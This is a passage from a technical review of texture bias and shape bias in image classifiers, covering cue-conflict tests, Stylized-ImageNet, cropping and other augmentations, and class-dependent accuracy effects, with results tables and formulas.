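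Here $f_i$ is the set of feature maps in layer $i$, $n_i$ is the number of values in it, and $\mathcal{C}$ and $\mathcal{S}$ are the layers chosen for content and style. The content loss compares feature maps position by position, so $x$ must have an ear where the cat has one. The style loss compares Gram matrices. An entry of the Gram matrix multiplies two feature maps together at every position $p$ and adds up the products:

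$$G_{kl} = \sum_p A^k_p A^l_p$$

If one map responds to grey and another to wrinkles, the entry is large when grey and wrinkles occur in the same places. For example, the entry is 2 if both maps have responses of (1, 0, 1, 0), and 0 if one has (1, 0, 1, 0) and the other (0, 1, 0, 1). Shuffling the positions in both maps in the same way doesn't change the entry, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where. This is close to the definition of texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout.

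The algorithm then changes the pixels of $x$ step by step to lower $\mathcal{L}_c + \lambda\mathcal{L}_s$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the style term. The resulting image has the cat's layout and the elephant's texture, which covers the white background as well as the cat.

With 160 objects and 48 textures, 7,680 combinations were possible. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of them, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class. In 16 pairings the two classes are the same, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture, so shape and texture do not conflict in those 80 images. Geirhos and colleagues left them out of the shape-bias analysis, which is why Hermann and colleagues count 1,200 images.

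### People and networks on the same images

Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed immediately by visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The short exposure and the noise limit how long the brain can reprocess the image, which makes the comparison fairer to a network that passes each image through its layers once. Participants were told to click on the object they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer.

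Ten people classified all 1,280 images under these neutral instructions. Two more groups of ten classified the same images, one told to go by shape and the other by texture. Including six smaller experiments on the other kinds of picture, the study had 97 observers and 48,560 trials.

When people chose either the shape class or the texture class, they chose shape 95.9% of the time. The figures for the networks, all trained on ImageNet, were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave probabilities of 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving about 0.1% for all other classes, including every breed of cat.

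People told to go by shape answered almost exactly as they had under neutral instructions, and those told to go by texture still showed a substantial shape bias. The texture bias of networks was similar in much deeper, wider or more compact models, and in a 101-layer ResNet trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

In another control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer. People again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker. The researchers found these images harder to interpret because the shape and texture cues are less cleanly separated. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on how the images are made. Later critics of the cue-conflict test develop this point much further.

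### Stylized-ImageNet as an augmentation

If networks rely on texture because it is enough to solve ImageNet, they should learn shape when texture stops being informative. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting each photograph once in the style of a painting drawn at random from a set of 79,434. Two photographs of lemurs would both keep the label "lemur" but get the brushwork of different paintings, so texture has almost nothing to do with the label.

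The pixel-by-pixel search described above would have been far too slow for more than a million images. Stylized-ImageNet uses a faster method, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, also use. It changes each value $a$ in a feature map of the photograph to

$$a' = \mu_s + \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_c}\,(a-\mu_c)$$

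An encoder network first turns both pictures into feature maps. The formula replaces the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of each of the photograph's maps with those of the painting's corresponding map, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Suppose a map has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the photograph, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 in the painting. A value of 9, two standard deviations above the mean, becomes 2, still two standard deviations above the new mean. The peaks stay in the same places, but their heights now depend on the painting. Using a different algorithm for the training images than for the cue-conflict images also meant a network could not do well on the test just by getting used to one algorithm's quirks.

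A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. This is strong evidence that the architecture can learn to classify by shape.

Geirhos and colleagues also used BagNets to check whether stylisation removes local cues. BagNets are modified ResNet-50s whose features each cover only a small patch, so they cannot relate distant parts of an object. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. With 33-by-33 patches, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 48.9%. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. Stylisation destroys most of the evidence in very small patches, but a 33-pixel patch is still fairly useful, perhaps because it can contain an eye or the curve of a handle.

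The ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet reached only 16.4% top-5 accuracy on stylised images, while the one trained on stylised images reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that shape-based features generalise well. However, their stylised networks started from weights trained on ordinary ImageNet, so that earlier training may account for some of the 82.6%.

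### Mixing stylised and ordinary photographs

Training on stylised images alone lowered top-1 accuracy by 16 points, so Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on stylised images and ordinary photographs together. They then fine-tuned that network, meaning they trained it further, on ordinary photographs only. They tested all the networks on ImageNet, on corrupted images, and as the starting point for object detectors, which must name each object and draw a box around it.

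| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Detection, Pascal VOC | Detection, MS COCO | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 | 52.3 | 76.7 |
| Stylised only | 60.2% | 70.6 | 51.9 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 74.0 | 53.8 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 75.1 | 55.2 | 73.8 |

The detection scores are average precision, where a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. The ImageNet-C score is the error averaged over the 15 corruptions.

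The toy model with two cues gives a rough idea of why mixing restores accuracy. If a random texture replaces the real one in every training image, the texture weight falls to zero and accuracy on ordinary images drops from 97.7% to 92.1%. Now suppose that only half of the images get a random texture, and that it varies as much as a real one. The average of $x_S x_T$ falls from 1 to 0.5, as does the average of $x_T$ times the label:

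$$1.5\,w_S + 0.5\,w_T = 1, \qquad 0.5\,w_S + 1.5\,w_T = 0.5$$

The solution is $w_S = 0.625$ and $w_T = 0.125$. Accuracy on ordinary images recovers to 95.2%, and a clashing image with $x_S = +1$ and $x_T = -1$ scores $+0.5$, so shape still determines the prediction. In the real experiment, mixing recovered about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy, compared with half in the toy model. A deep network may be able to detect that an image is painted and discount texture only then, which a fixed pair of weights can't do.

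The fine-tuned network scored 0.6 points higher than the ordinary one on ImageNet, but it had also trained for longer. Extra training alone is probably not the reason, since another group later doubled the ordinary training of a ResNet-50 and saw no gain. Fine-tuning also removed about 60% of the improvement on corrupted images. The paper doesn't report shape bias for either network trained on both stylised images and ordinary photographs, so it is unclear how much of the rise in shape bias from 22% to 81% remained once ordinary photographs were back in the training data.

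The robustness results differed between benchmarks. On the paper's own set of distortions, including noise, low contrast and warping, the network trained only on stylised images did better than the ordinary one in almost every case. The exception was blur, which Geirhos and colleagues attributed to the sharp edges in paintings. On ImageNet-C, the same network did better on noise but much worse on blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression, and its average error was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. Joint training improved results on 13 of the 15 corruptions. The network known to have a strong shape bias was therefore not the robust one on this benchmark. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) suggests that stylisation may help as a form of augmentation, and that shape bias may be a by-product.

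### A new texture at every step

Stylized-ImageNet contains one fixed repainting of each photograph, so every pass through the data uses the same painted lemur. Jackson and colleagues wanted a fresh style each time. Their style-transfer network describes a style by a list of 100 numbers, and they drew these numbers at random from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the styles of real paintings. The style that the network applies to a photograph $c$ is

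$$z = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma) + (1-\alpha)\,P(c)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$ is the random draw, $P(c)$ is the photograph's own style and $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the picture hardly changes. On STL-10, a dataset with only 500 labelled training images per class, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 worked best, with two ordinary images for every stylised one. Each repainting took about two milliseconds.

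The most informative tests used Office, a dataset with 31 kinds of office object photographed in three ways. A ResNet-50 trained on Amazon product shots and webcam pictures correctly classified 48.8% of photographs from a good camera without augmentation and 61.4% with random styles. Seven conventional augmentations, including flips, crops and colour changes, gave 77.8%, and combining them with random styles gave 92.2%. When the product shots were the test set instead, no method did well, but the combination was again best, at 24.4% against 13.0% without augmentation. With a different network, Inception-v3, random styles also beat random colour changes by 3 to 4 points in all three arrangements of training and test sets, so repainting contributes something beyond new colours.

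Style augmentation raised accuracy on STL-10 but lowered it on ImageNet. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this is because texture predicts the label more strongly in ImageNet. Dataset size could also explain the difference, since STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled images to train on, and almost any augmentation helps more when there are so few. Jackson and colleagues did not measure shape bias, so the claim that their networks relied less on texture is based only on accuracy.

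Umakantha, Semedo and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, gave training images the style of another photograph in the same batch, then blended the result about equally with the original. They also added a loss that penalises a network for giving different predictions to the original and two stylised copies. Of the augmentations they tried, this combination gave a small vision transformer the best accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-C, but others did better on both for ResNet-50. The combination increased shape bias in both architectures, which suggests that a higher shape bias doesn't guarantee the highest accuracy.

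### Labelling the texture as well

All these methods teach a network to ignore texture, although texture is often useful. Lemons and oranges, for example, have similar outlines. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, therefore kept the texture and gave it a share of the label. They made each conflict image from two training photographs, such as a chimpanzee for shape and a lemon for texture, and used the label

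$$\tilde y = \gamma\,y_s + (1-\gamma)\,y_t$$

where $y_s$ is the label of the shape and $y_t$ that of the texture. With their setting of $\gamma = 0.8$, the picture counts as 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. The network trains on ordinary photographs alongside these images. It keeps separate normalisation statistics for the two kinds, so the odd colours of the conflict images don't disturb its processing of normal ones.

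Changing $\gamma$ changes the labels but not the images, so this design isolates the effect of the labels. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding conflict images gave 76.2% when they were labelled by shape alone, 75.3% when they were labelled by texture alone and 76.9% with the split label. Any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 improved on ordinary training. The gain was larger for a 152-layer ResNet, which rose from 78.6% to 79.8%.

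Li, Yu and colleagues also tested shape and texture separately. On ImageNet-Sketch, the split-label ResNet-50 scored 28.4%, against 23.8% for ordinary training and 27.9% with shape labels only. On a dataset of materials such as fabric and wood, after retraining the last layer, it scored 75.8%, against 74.6% for ordinary training and 79.2% with texture labels only. The split-label network therefore beat the ordinary one on both tests, although training with texture labels only scored 3.4 points higher on materials.

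In a smaller study with 200 classes, shape-trained and texture-trained networks failed on different objects. The shape-trained network did well on obelisks and poorly on fur coats. The texture-trained network did well on brain coral and poorly on trolleybuses, whose sides carry many different advertisements. A network that uses only one cue will do badly on some classes, however well it uses that cue.

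### Edges over shuffled patches

Removing the texture does not by itself force a network to learn an object's overall form. Tripathi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Edges to Shapes to Concepts*, tried to reward this directly with an augmentation they named ELEAS. It takes the edges of one photograph, $s$, and a second photograph, $t$, divided into 4-by-4 patches and shuffled. It then overlays them as

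$$\lambda\,t + (1-\lambda)\,s$$

with the label of the edge image. The value of $\lambda$ is random and averages 0.8, so the edges are usually faint. Since the shuffled picture contains edges too, finding edges isn't enough, and the network has to pick out those that form an object. Unlike style transfer, the method needs no second neural network.

Tripathi and colleagues compared ELEAS with split-label training. Their results for ResNet-50 were:

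| Measure | Ordinary | Split labels | ELEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.4% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | 75.0 | 67.5 | 58.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch accuracy | 23.5% | 28.3% | 29.7% |
| Accuracy on line drawings | 13.8% | 22.5% | 35.6% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 54.4% | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| Shape bias | 19.8% | 23.1% | 23.5% |

ELEAS cut the ImageNet-C error by 16.5 points, but the shape bias barely changed. Tripathi and colleagues argue that the shape-bias score favours networks trained on style-transfer images and leaves out many test pictures. Their other measure, which estimates the share of a network's internal features that encode shape, rose only modestly, from 17.0% to 19.5%.

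The ResNet-50 improved greatly on line drawings, which resemble the edge maps it had trained on, but not at all on silhouettes, which have the same outline but no internal lines. So it may have become better at using edges without relying more on the outline. Deeper networks did improve on silhouettes, with the 101-layer ResNet rising from 49.4% to 61.3%.

As the basis for an object detector on MS COCO, that 101-layer network scored 41.7 with ELEAS, 39.9 with ordinary training and 37.8 with split labels. This measure is stricter than the one in the earlier table. Split labels hurt detection even though they had helped classification. For a small vision transformer, ELEAS raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.6% to 80.6%. The transformers had already trained on ImageNet before training for another 20,000 steps with the augmentation, so some of that gain may come from the extra training.

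### Stylised training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use stylised training, though often for new purposes. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) uses it to test measures of shape and texture bias. The study trained a 101-layer ResNet and a vision transformer on stylised ImageNet to get extreme shape bias, and the same two architectures on images with shuffled patches to get extreme texture bias. Both the older cue-conflict score and the study's new one placed the two groups at opposite ends, as a sound measure should. The networks trained on shuffled patches were more accurate on ordinary photographs than the stylised ones, which fits the earlier finding that ImageNet can largely be solved from local evidence.

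Researchers have also used stylisation for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that fully stylised training on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, raised a convolutional network's shape bias by more than 30 points. This isn't comparable with the 59-point gain that Geirhos and colleagues reported, because the two studies used different tests.

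Siedel and colleagues combined stylisation with photographs from an image generator. Such images often have convincing shapes but slightly wrong textures, which stylisation replaces. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, their baseline network reached 77.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.8% on corrupted ones. Stylisation alone raised these figures to 78.9% and 62.3%. Adding generated images and TrivialAugment raised them to 82.4% and 71.6%. Clean accuracy was highest when 40% of the generated images were stylised, even though stylisation made them statistically less like real photographs.

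Stylisation raised clean accuracy here but had lowered it on ImageNet. CIFAR images are so small that they contain little fine texture to lose, and Siedel and colleagues stylised only some of them. They think their networks learned from the shapes in the generated images, but they did not measure shape bias. Stylisation also made training two to three times slower. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) changes the network instead of the images. Max pooling keeps the largest value in a small window of a feature map, and dilation spreads the window over a wider area.

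### What the original comparison left open

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that texture bias came from the ImageNet training data, not the design of the networks. Their ResNet-50 trained on stylised images partly supports this, because the same design learned to favour shape. But a network's training data include both the photographs and any changes the training procedure makes to them. Hermann and colleagues point out that the original experiments used standard random cropping, with crops as small as 8% of the picture.

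The cue-conflict comparison varied the architecture but not the augmentation, so it could not show how much of a network's texture bias came from its architecture and how much from the crops it was trained on. Even the spread from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet is hard to interpret, since those networks came pretrained from different sources and may have differed in more than their layers. Results from the network trained on stylised images don't separate the two effects either, because applying the styles of random paintings makes texture useless for classification however much of the outline the crops remove. Doing so would require training one architecture on the same photographs several times, changing only the crops.

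## Random crops compared with colour, blur and noise

Hermann and colleagues trained four network designs on the same ImageNet photographs, once with the standard random crops and once with a fixed centre crop. They tested both versions on the cue-conflict images from Geirhos and colleagues. In all four designs, the version trained on random crops had the lower shape bias. Distorting colours, blurring pictures and adding noise increased shape bias, and a ResNet-50 trained with all three, along with milder crops, chose shape more often than texture.

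### What a crop leaves in the picture

Hermann and colleagues expected random crops to favour texture because each crop cuts off a different part of the outline of a large object in the middle of a photograph. The object's texture usually survives, so it becomes a more reliable guide to the label than the outline.

A simplified case shows how uneven the damage can be. Suppose a square object sits in the middle of a square photograph and fills 36% of it, about the ImageNet average. Each crop is also square, is equally likely to have any area from 8% to 100% of the photograph, and can be anywhere within it. Every crop then contains at least part of the object's surface, but only about 47% of crops contain the whole object. If the minimum crop area is raised from 8% to 64%, every crop contains the whole object.

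In the two-cue toy model, disturbing the shape cue during training shifted weight to texture. Real crops disturb texture too. Enlarging the smallest square crop to full size magnifies the fur about three and a half times, so the network has to recognise fur at many scales. But this seems a much milder disturbance than losing most of the outline.

### Random crops against centre crops

The centre-crop networks trained on the same view of each photograph in every pass, apart from mirror flips. In this table, each cell gives the result with random crops and then with centre crops:

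| Measure | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 28.2% → 37.5% | 11.2% → 15.8% | 19.5% → 28.4% | 23.1% → 27.9% |
| Shape answers | 16.4% → 19.3% | 7.6% → 10.7% | 11.7% → 16.3% | 15.1% → 19.8% |
| Texture answers | 41.8% → 32.1% | 60.1% → 57.1% | 48.4% → 41.1% | 50.2% → 51.2% |
| Clean accuracy | 56.4% → 50.7% | 71.8% → 62.5% | 76.6% → 70.7% | 80.3% → 77.3% |

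All four networks gave more shape answers with centre crops. Three gave fewer texture answers, but Inception-ResNet v2 gave slightly more, so its shape bias went up only because it recognised more shapes. More shape answers also account for most of the change in ResNet-50. Its shape bias would have reached 25.2% if only its shape answers had changed, and 22.2% if only its texture answers had changed.

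With centre crops, every network still favoured texture, and none came near the 95.9% shape bias that Geirhos and colleagues measured in people. Random cropping therefore explains only part of the texture bias.

Centre crops also lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 9 points, which complicates the comparison. A network that sees the same crop of each image every time has less varied training data and overfits sooner. Inception-ResNet v2 reached its best accuracy after 58 passes through the data with centre crops and after 122 with random ones. The shorter training, rather than the content of the crops, could in principle have raised its shape bias. However, the centre-crop version gave more shape answers at every stage of training, which is evidence against this explanation.

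In *Supplementary Material for "The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias"*, Hermann and colleagues also raised the minimum area of the random crops for ResNet-50 from 8% to 16%, 32%, 48% and 64%, and changed nothing else. As the minimum area increased, shape bias rose and clean accuracy fell. Every network trained on a fresh crop in each pass, so the result doesn't depend on comparing random crops with a single fixed view. This is probably the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, although larger crops also overlap more and so give the network less variety.

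The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Another centre-crop ResNet-50 in the supplementary material, trained with different software, had a shape bias of 25.9%. A widely used pretrained ResNet-50 with standard random crops scored 22.1%. That gap is under 4 points, compared with almost 9 in the main experiment.

Differences in training also affect the original comparison between architectures. Geirhos and colleagues first reported scores of 42.9% for AlexNet and 17.2% for VGG-16. When they tested versions from another software library, trained with standard random crops, the scores dropped to 25.3% and 9.2%. The score for one architecture can evidently differ by almost 18 points depending on how it was trained, which is more than most of the gaps between architectures.

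### Colour, blur and noise one at a time

Most photographs in the large datasets show well-lit scenes, while people see objects in all kinds of light. Hermann and colleagues therefore guessed that training with more varied viewing conditions might lead models to use shape more as people do. They tested six augmentations on ResNet-50, applying each to a random half of the training images.

Colour distortion shifted the colours of most of the selected pictures and removed colour entirely from some. Blur smoothed each picture over a window a tenth of its width, and noise changed the pixel values at random. For comparison, they also tried turning pictures by a multiple of 90 degrees, blanking out a square (cutout), and a Sobel filter, which keeps mainly the edges. They repeated all six tests with centre crops and no flips:

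| Augmentation | Shape bias, random crops | Clean accuracy, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Clean accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the six | 19.5% | 76.6% | 25.2% | 69.7% |
| Rotation | 19.4% | 75.7% | 19.1% | 70.7% |
| Cutout | 21.4% | 76.9% | 20.3% | 71.5% |
| Sobel filter | 24.8% | 71.2% | 25.1% | 52.4% |
| Blur | 25.2% | 75.8% | 29.6% | 68.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 33.3% | 69.9% |
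| Noise | 30.7% | 75.6% | 42.2% | 67.7% |

Blur, colour distortion and noise, which leave an object's outline in place, raised shape bias with both random and centre crops. Rotation and cutout, which disturb the object's form, lowered shape bias by about 6 and 5 points respectively with centre crops, but neither had much effect with random crops. This fits the crop hypothesis. Cutout blanks out a square that hides part of the outline, much as a crop does, and that may matter less when random cropping has already made the outline unreliable.

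Hermann and colleagues report that augmentations that reduce texture bias have a stronger effect with centre crops than with random crops. Noise raised shape bias by 17 points with centre crops and 11 with random crops. Colour distortion also had a stronger effect with centre crops, but blur had a slightly weaker one.

### Adding the changes together

The next experiment started from the standard ResNet-50 and added one change at a time, keeping all the earlier ones. The last two columns give accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet, which neither network trained on.

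| Change added | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Clean accuracy | Sketches | Stylised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| Minimum crop of 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
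| Augmenting 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| 270 passes instead of 90 | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

The final network's shape bias of 62.2% reflects a real shift from texture to shape. Its answers matched one or the other on 61.6% of the images, about the same as the standard network's 60.1%, but more than half of the texture answers had become shape answers.

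Colour, blur and noise were not enough to make the network favour shape. Together they raised shape bias to 36.1%, and the largest single step, 12.6 points, came from restricting the crops. (The figures for colour plus blur match those for noise alone in the earlier table exactly, apart from accuracy, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.)

Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but 7.4 of those 8.1 points came from colour distortion, blur and noise. The later changes added 26 points of shape bias and only 0.7 points of accuracy on sketches. Colour distortion alone added 5.7 points, perhaps because it trained the network on some colourless pictures, and sketches have no colour. So the improvement on sketches is weak evidence that the network had learned to use the whole outline.

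### Shape is not harder to learn when the labels require it

Augmentation would not help much if convolutional networks were bad at learning shape. Hermann and colleagues tested whether they are by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on three sets of images in which shape and texture vary independently. They trained one copy of each network to name the shape and another to name the texture, using between 5% and 100% of the training images, and compared how well and how quickly the copies learned.

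The clearest results came from Navon figures, which psychologists use to study how people see wholes and parts. A Navon figure is a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from tiny S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Naming the large letter and naming the small one involve the same 26 letters and differ only in scale, so these tasks are easier to compare than recognising an animal by its outline and by its fur. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and in less time.

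The other two sets were the cue-conflict images and ImageNet-C, where the type of corruption served as the "texture". The networks learned shape on these sets too, but the comparison is harder to interpret because nobody knows how much shape or texture information the images contain. Even human participants, told by Geirhos and colleagues to classify the cue-conflict images by texture, were right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

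A BagNet limited to patches of 17 by 17 pixels learned texture better than shape on both the Navon figures and the cue-conflict images. Learning shape in these images therefore seems to require combining information from a wider area, which an ordinary network can do.

These experiments show that the architecture can learn shape, but a network that can learn either cue well on its own could still rely on texture when both cues predict the label, as they usually do in photographs.

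ImageNet-trained networks also hold more shape information than their classifications reflect. Hermann and colleagues froze two centre-crop networks and trained a simple classifier on the values in their inner layers. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier correctly identified the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Shape became harder to recover in AlexNet's final layers and after ResNet-50 averaged its feature maps. The texture bias therefore lies partly in how the last layers use the available information.

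### The trade-off with clean accuracy

The most shape-biased ResNet-50 was 5.5 points less accurate on clean images than the standard one. Colour, blur and noise together raised shape bias by 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, while restricting the crops raised shape bias by another 12.6 points and lowered accuracy by another 2.4.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy in their own ResNet-50s. Average accuracy was 76.8% when crops could keep as little as 8% of the picture, the standard minimum, and 74.7% when they had to keep at least 60%. The drop probably comes partly from less varied training images and partly from the models using texture less, since texture is useful on ImageNet.

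Training settings also affected shape bias. In an experiment reported in the supplementary material, Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 16 broad classes with many combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Higher learning rates gave a higher shape bias, but the settings with the highest accuracy did not have the highest shape bias. The researchers suggest that large steps make training noisier, which may act somewhat like adding noise to the pictures.

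However, better architectures and longer training can evidently improve the use of shape without reducing accuracy. Across 16 strong ImageNet architectures trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. A ResNet-50 trained for 1,000 passes with random crops, colour distortion and blur reached a shape bias of 40.4% at 76.3% clean accuracy, almost as accurate as the standard network. The loss of accuracy seems to come mainly from particular choices, such as avoiding tight crops.

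### Self-supervised networks and attention

Self-supervised training uses no labels. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for copies of different photographs. One might expect random crops to make such a network rely heavily on texture, since two small crops of a horse may have little in common except the coat.

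Hermann and colleagues compared several self-supervised methods by freezing each network and training a classifier on top. The SimCLR ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary supervised network. But a supervised ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR's augmentations had a shape bias of 40.4%, so the augmentations probably explain the difference better than the absence of labels does.

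The exemplar method, which trains the network to give similar outputs for eight altered crops of each photograph, gave the lowest ResNet-50 shape bias, 14.4%. With AlexNet it gave 29.9%, within a tenth of a point of supervised training. Training ResNet-50 to tell how far a picture has been rotated raised its shape bias to 32.3%, mostly because the network became worse at texture. Its texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, while its shape answers barely changed, from 13.5% to 14.2%.

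None of these comparisons varied the crops while keeping the self-supervised method fixed, so they don't isolate the effect of cropping. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local self-attention lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%, which suggests that convolution is not the main source of the texture bias. But this test didn't vary the crops either, so it doesn't show how a vision transformer responds to tighter crops. The evidence on transformers and cropping is about which classes lose accuracy rather than shape bias.

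### Which classes lose accuracy

If cropping removes some kinds of evidence and leaves others, it should help some classes and hurt others. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* by training 20 ResNet-50s at each of many minimum crop sizes. Going from no cropping to the standard 8% minimum raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%. With the best minimum for each class, overall accuracy would have been 79.4% instead of 77.1%.

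They also tested six pretrained networks on crops of different sizes to find out how small a crop can be before it no longer shows its class. Average accuracy began to fall when crops kept less than about 30% of the picture. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. Crops of the same size therefore remove the evidence for the label far more often in some classes than in others.

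The effect of cropping depended heavily on architecture. For each class, Balestriero and colleagues tested the hypothesis that cropping had raised accuracy. At 95% confidence, they rejected it for 4.5% of classes with ResNet-50, 1.0% with a small vision transformer and 0.1% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. Chance alone could produce rejections for up to 5% of classes at this level. At 99% confidence, chance could explain at most 1%, but they still rejected the hypothesis for 2.6% of classes with ResNet-50. The figure for the transformer was 0.7%.

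The damage can carry over to other tasks. The researchers froze their ImageNet networks and trained only a new final layer on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species. For one species, accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training had used random crops.

The later work with more complete labels showed that much of the apparent harm on ImageNet comes from the network choosing between two acceptable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also sorted the confusions that strong cropping made worse. About 53% involved similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 16% involved near-synonyms, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Another 21% involved things that often appear together. For instance, a crop from a photo labelled "academic gown" may contain only the mortarboard, so the network learns to call mortarboards gowns.

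The remaining 10% were between unrelated classes, such as bath towels and pillows. These objects have similar surfaces, so the confusion might well reflect greater use of texture, but Kirichenko and colleagues didn't measure shape bias. They found that cropping hurt a similar set of classes in a small vision transformer. Its accuracy on the harmed classes rose from 52.3% to 55.5% when they used milder crops for the ten classes it predicted too often.

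Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the experiment on much smaller pictures. They cropped every training image at a random position, shortening its sides by a fixed percentage, and enlarged the result. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy peaked at 76.4% with a 10% cut and fell to about 21% with a 70% cut. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% with a 36% cut. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% at a 10% cut and was close to zero at a 43% cut.

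Those losses are far more severe than on ImageNet, but the design probably exaggerates them. At a 43% cut, every training picture showed about a third of the original area, so the network never trained on a whole coat but was tested on whole ones. Standard random cropping includes some nearly complete pictures. The images are also small, so a crop leaves very few pixels.

The accuracy of a Swin transformer, which applies attention within small windows, started to drop quickly on dresses at a 47% cut, compared with 40% for ResNet-50 and 30% for EfficientNetV2S, both convolutional networks. Its best overall accuracy was slightly lower than ResNet-50's. Angelakis and Rass suggest a follow-up with a dataset of textures, since a chequered pattern should remain recognisable in even a small crop. This would be a more direct test of the crop mechanism than accuracy on coats.

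Methods that don't alter the images can also harm some classes more than others, so uneven harm is not in itself a sign of texture reliance. Weight decay failed Balestriero and colleagues' test for 30.3% of classes in ResNet-50, far more than cropping did. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the analysis to augmentations that combine two images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method to narrow the gap between the best and worst classes and reports results on five datasets.

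### Training modelled on infant vision

Hermann and colleagues applied colour changes, blur and noise at random throughout training. Human vision, by contrast, starts out blurry, pale and insensitive to faint contrasts, then improves. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) turned measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule for image classifiers.

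Each pass through the training data corresponds to a set number of months of life. At simulated age $t$, the procedure blurs the image to match the sharpness of vision at that age and mixes it with a grey copy:

$$I_t = (1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$$

Here $S_t$ is colour sensitivity, which rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, the procedure splits the image into waves of different widths (a Fourier transform), deletes the weak ones and puts the rest back together. It deletes every wave whose power is below

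$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(\lfloor t/\lambda\rfloor,\,1)}$$

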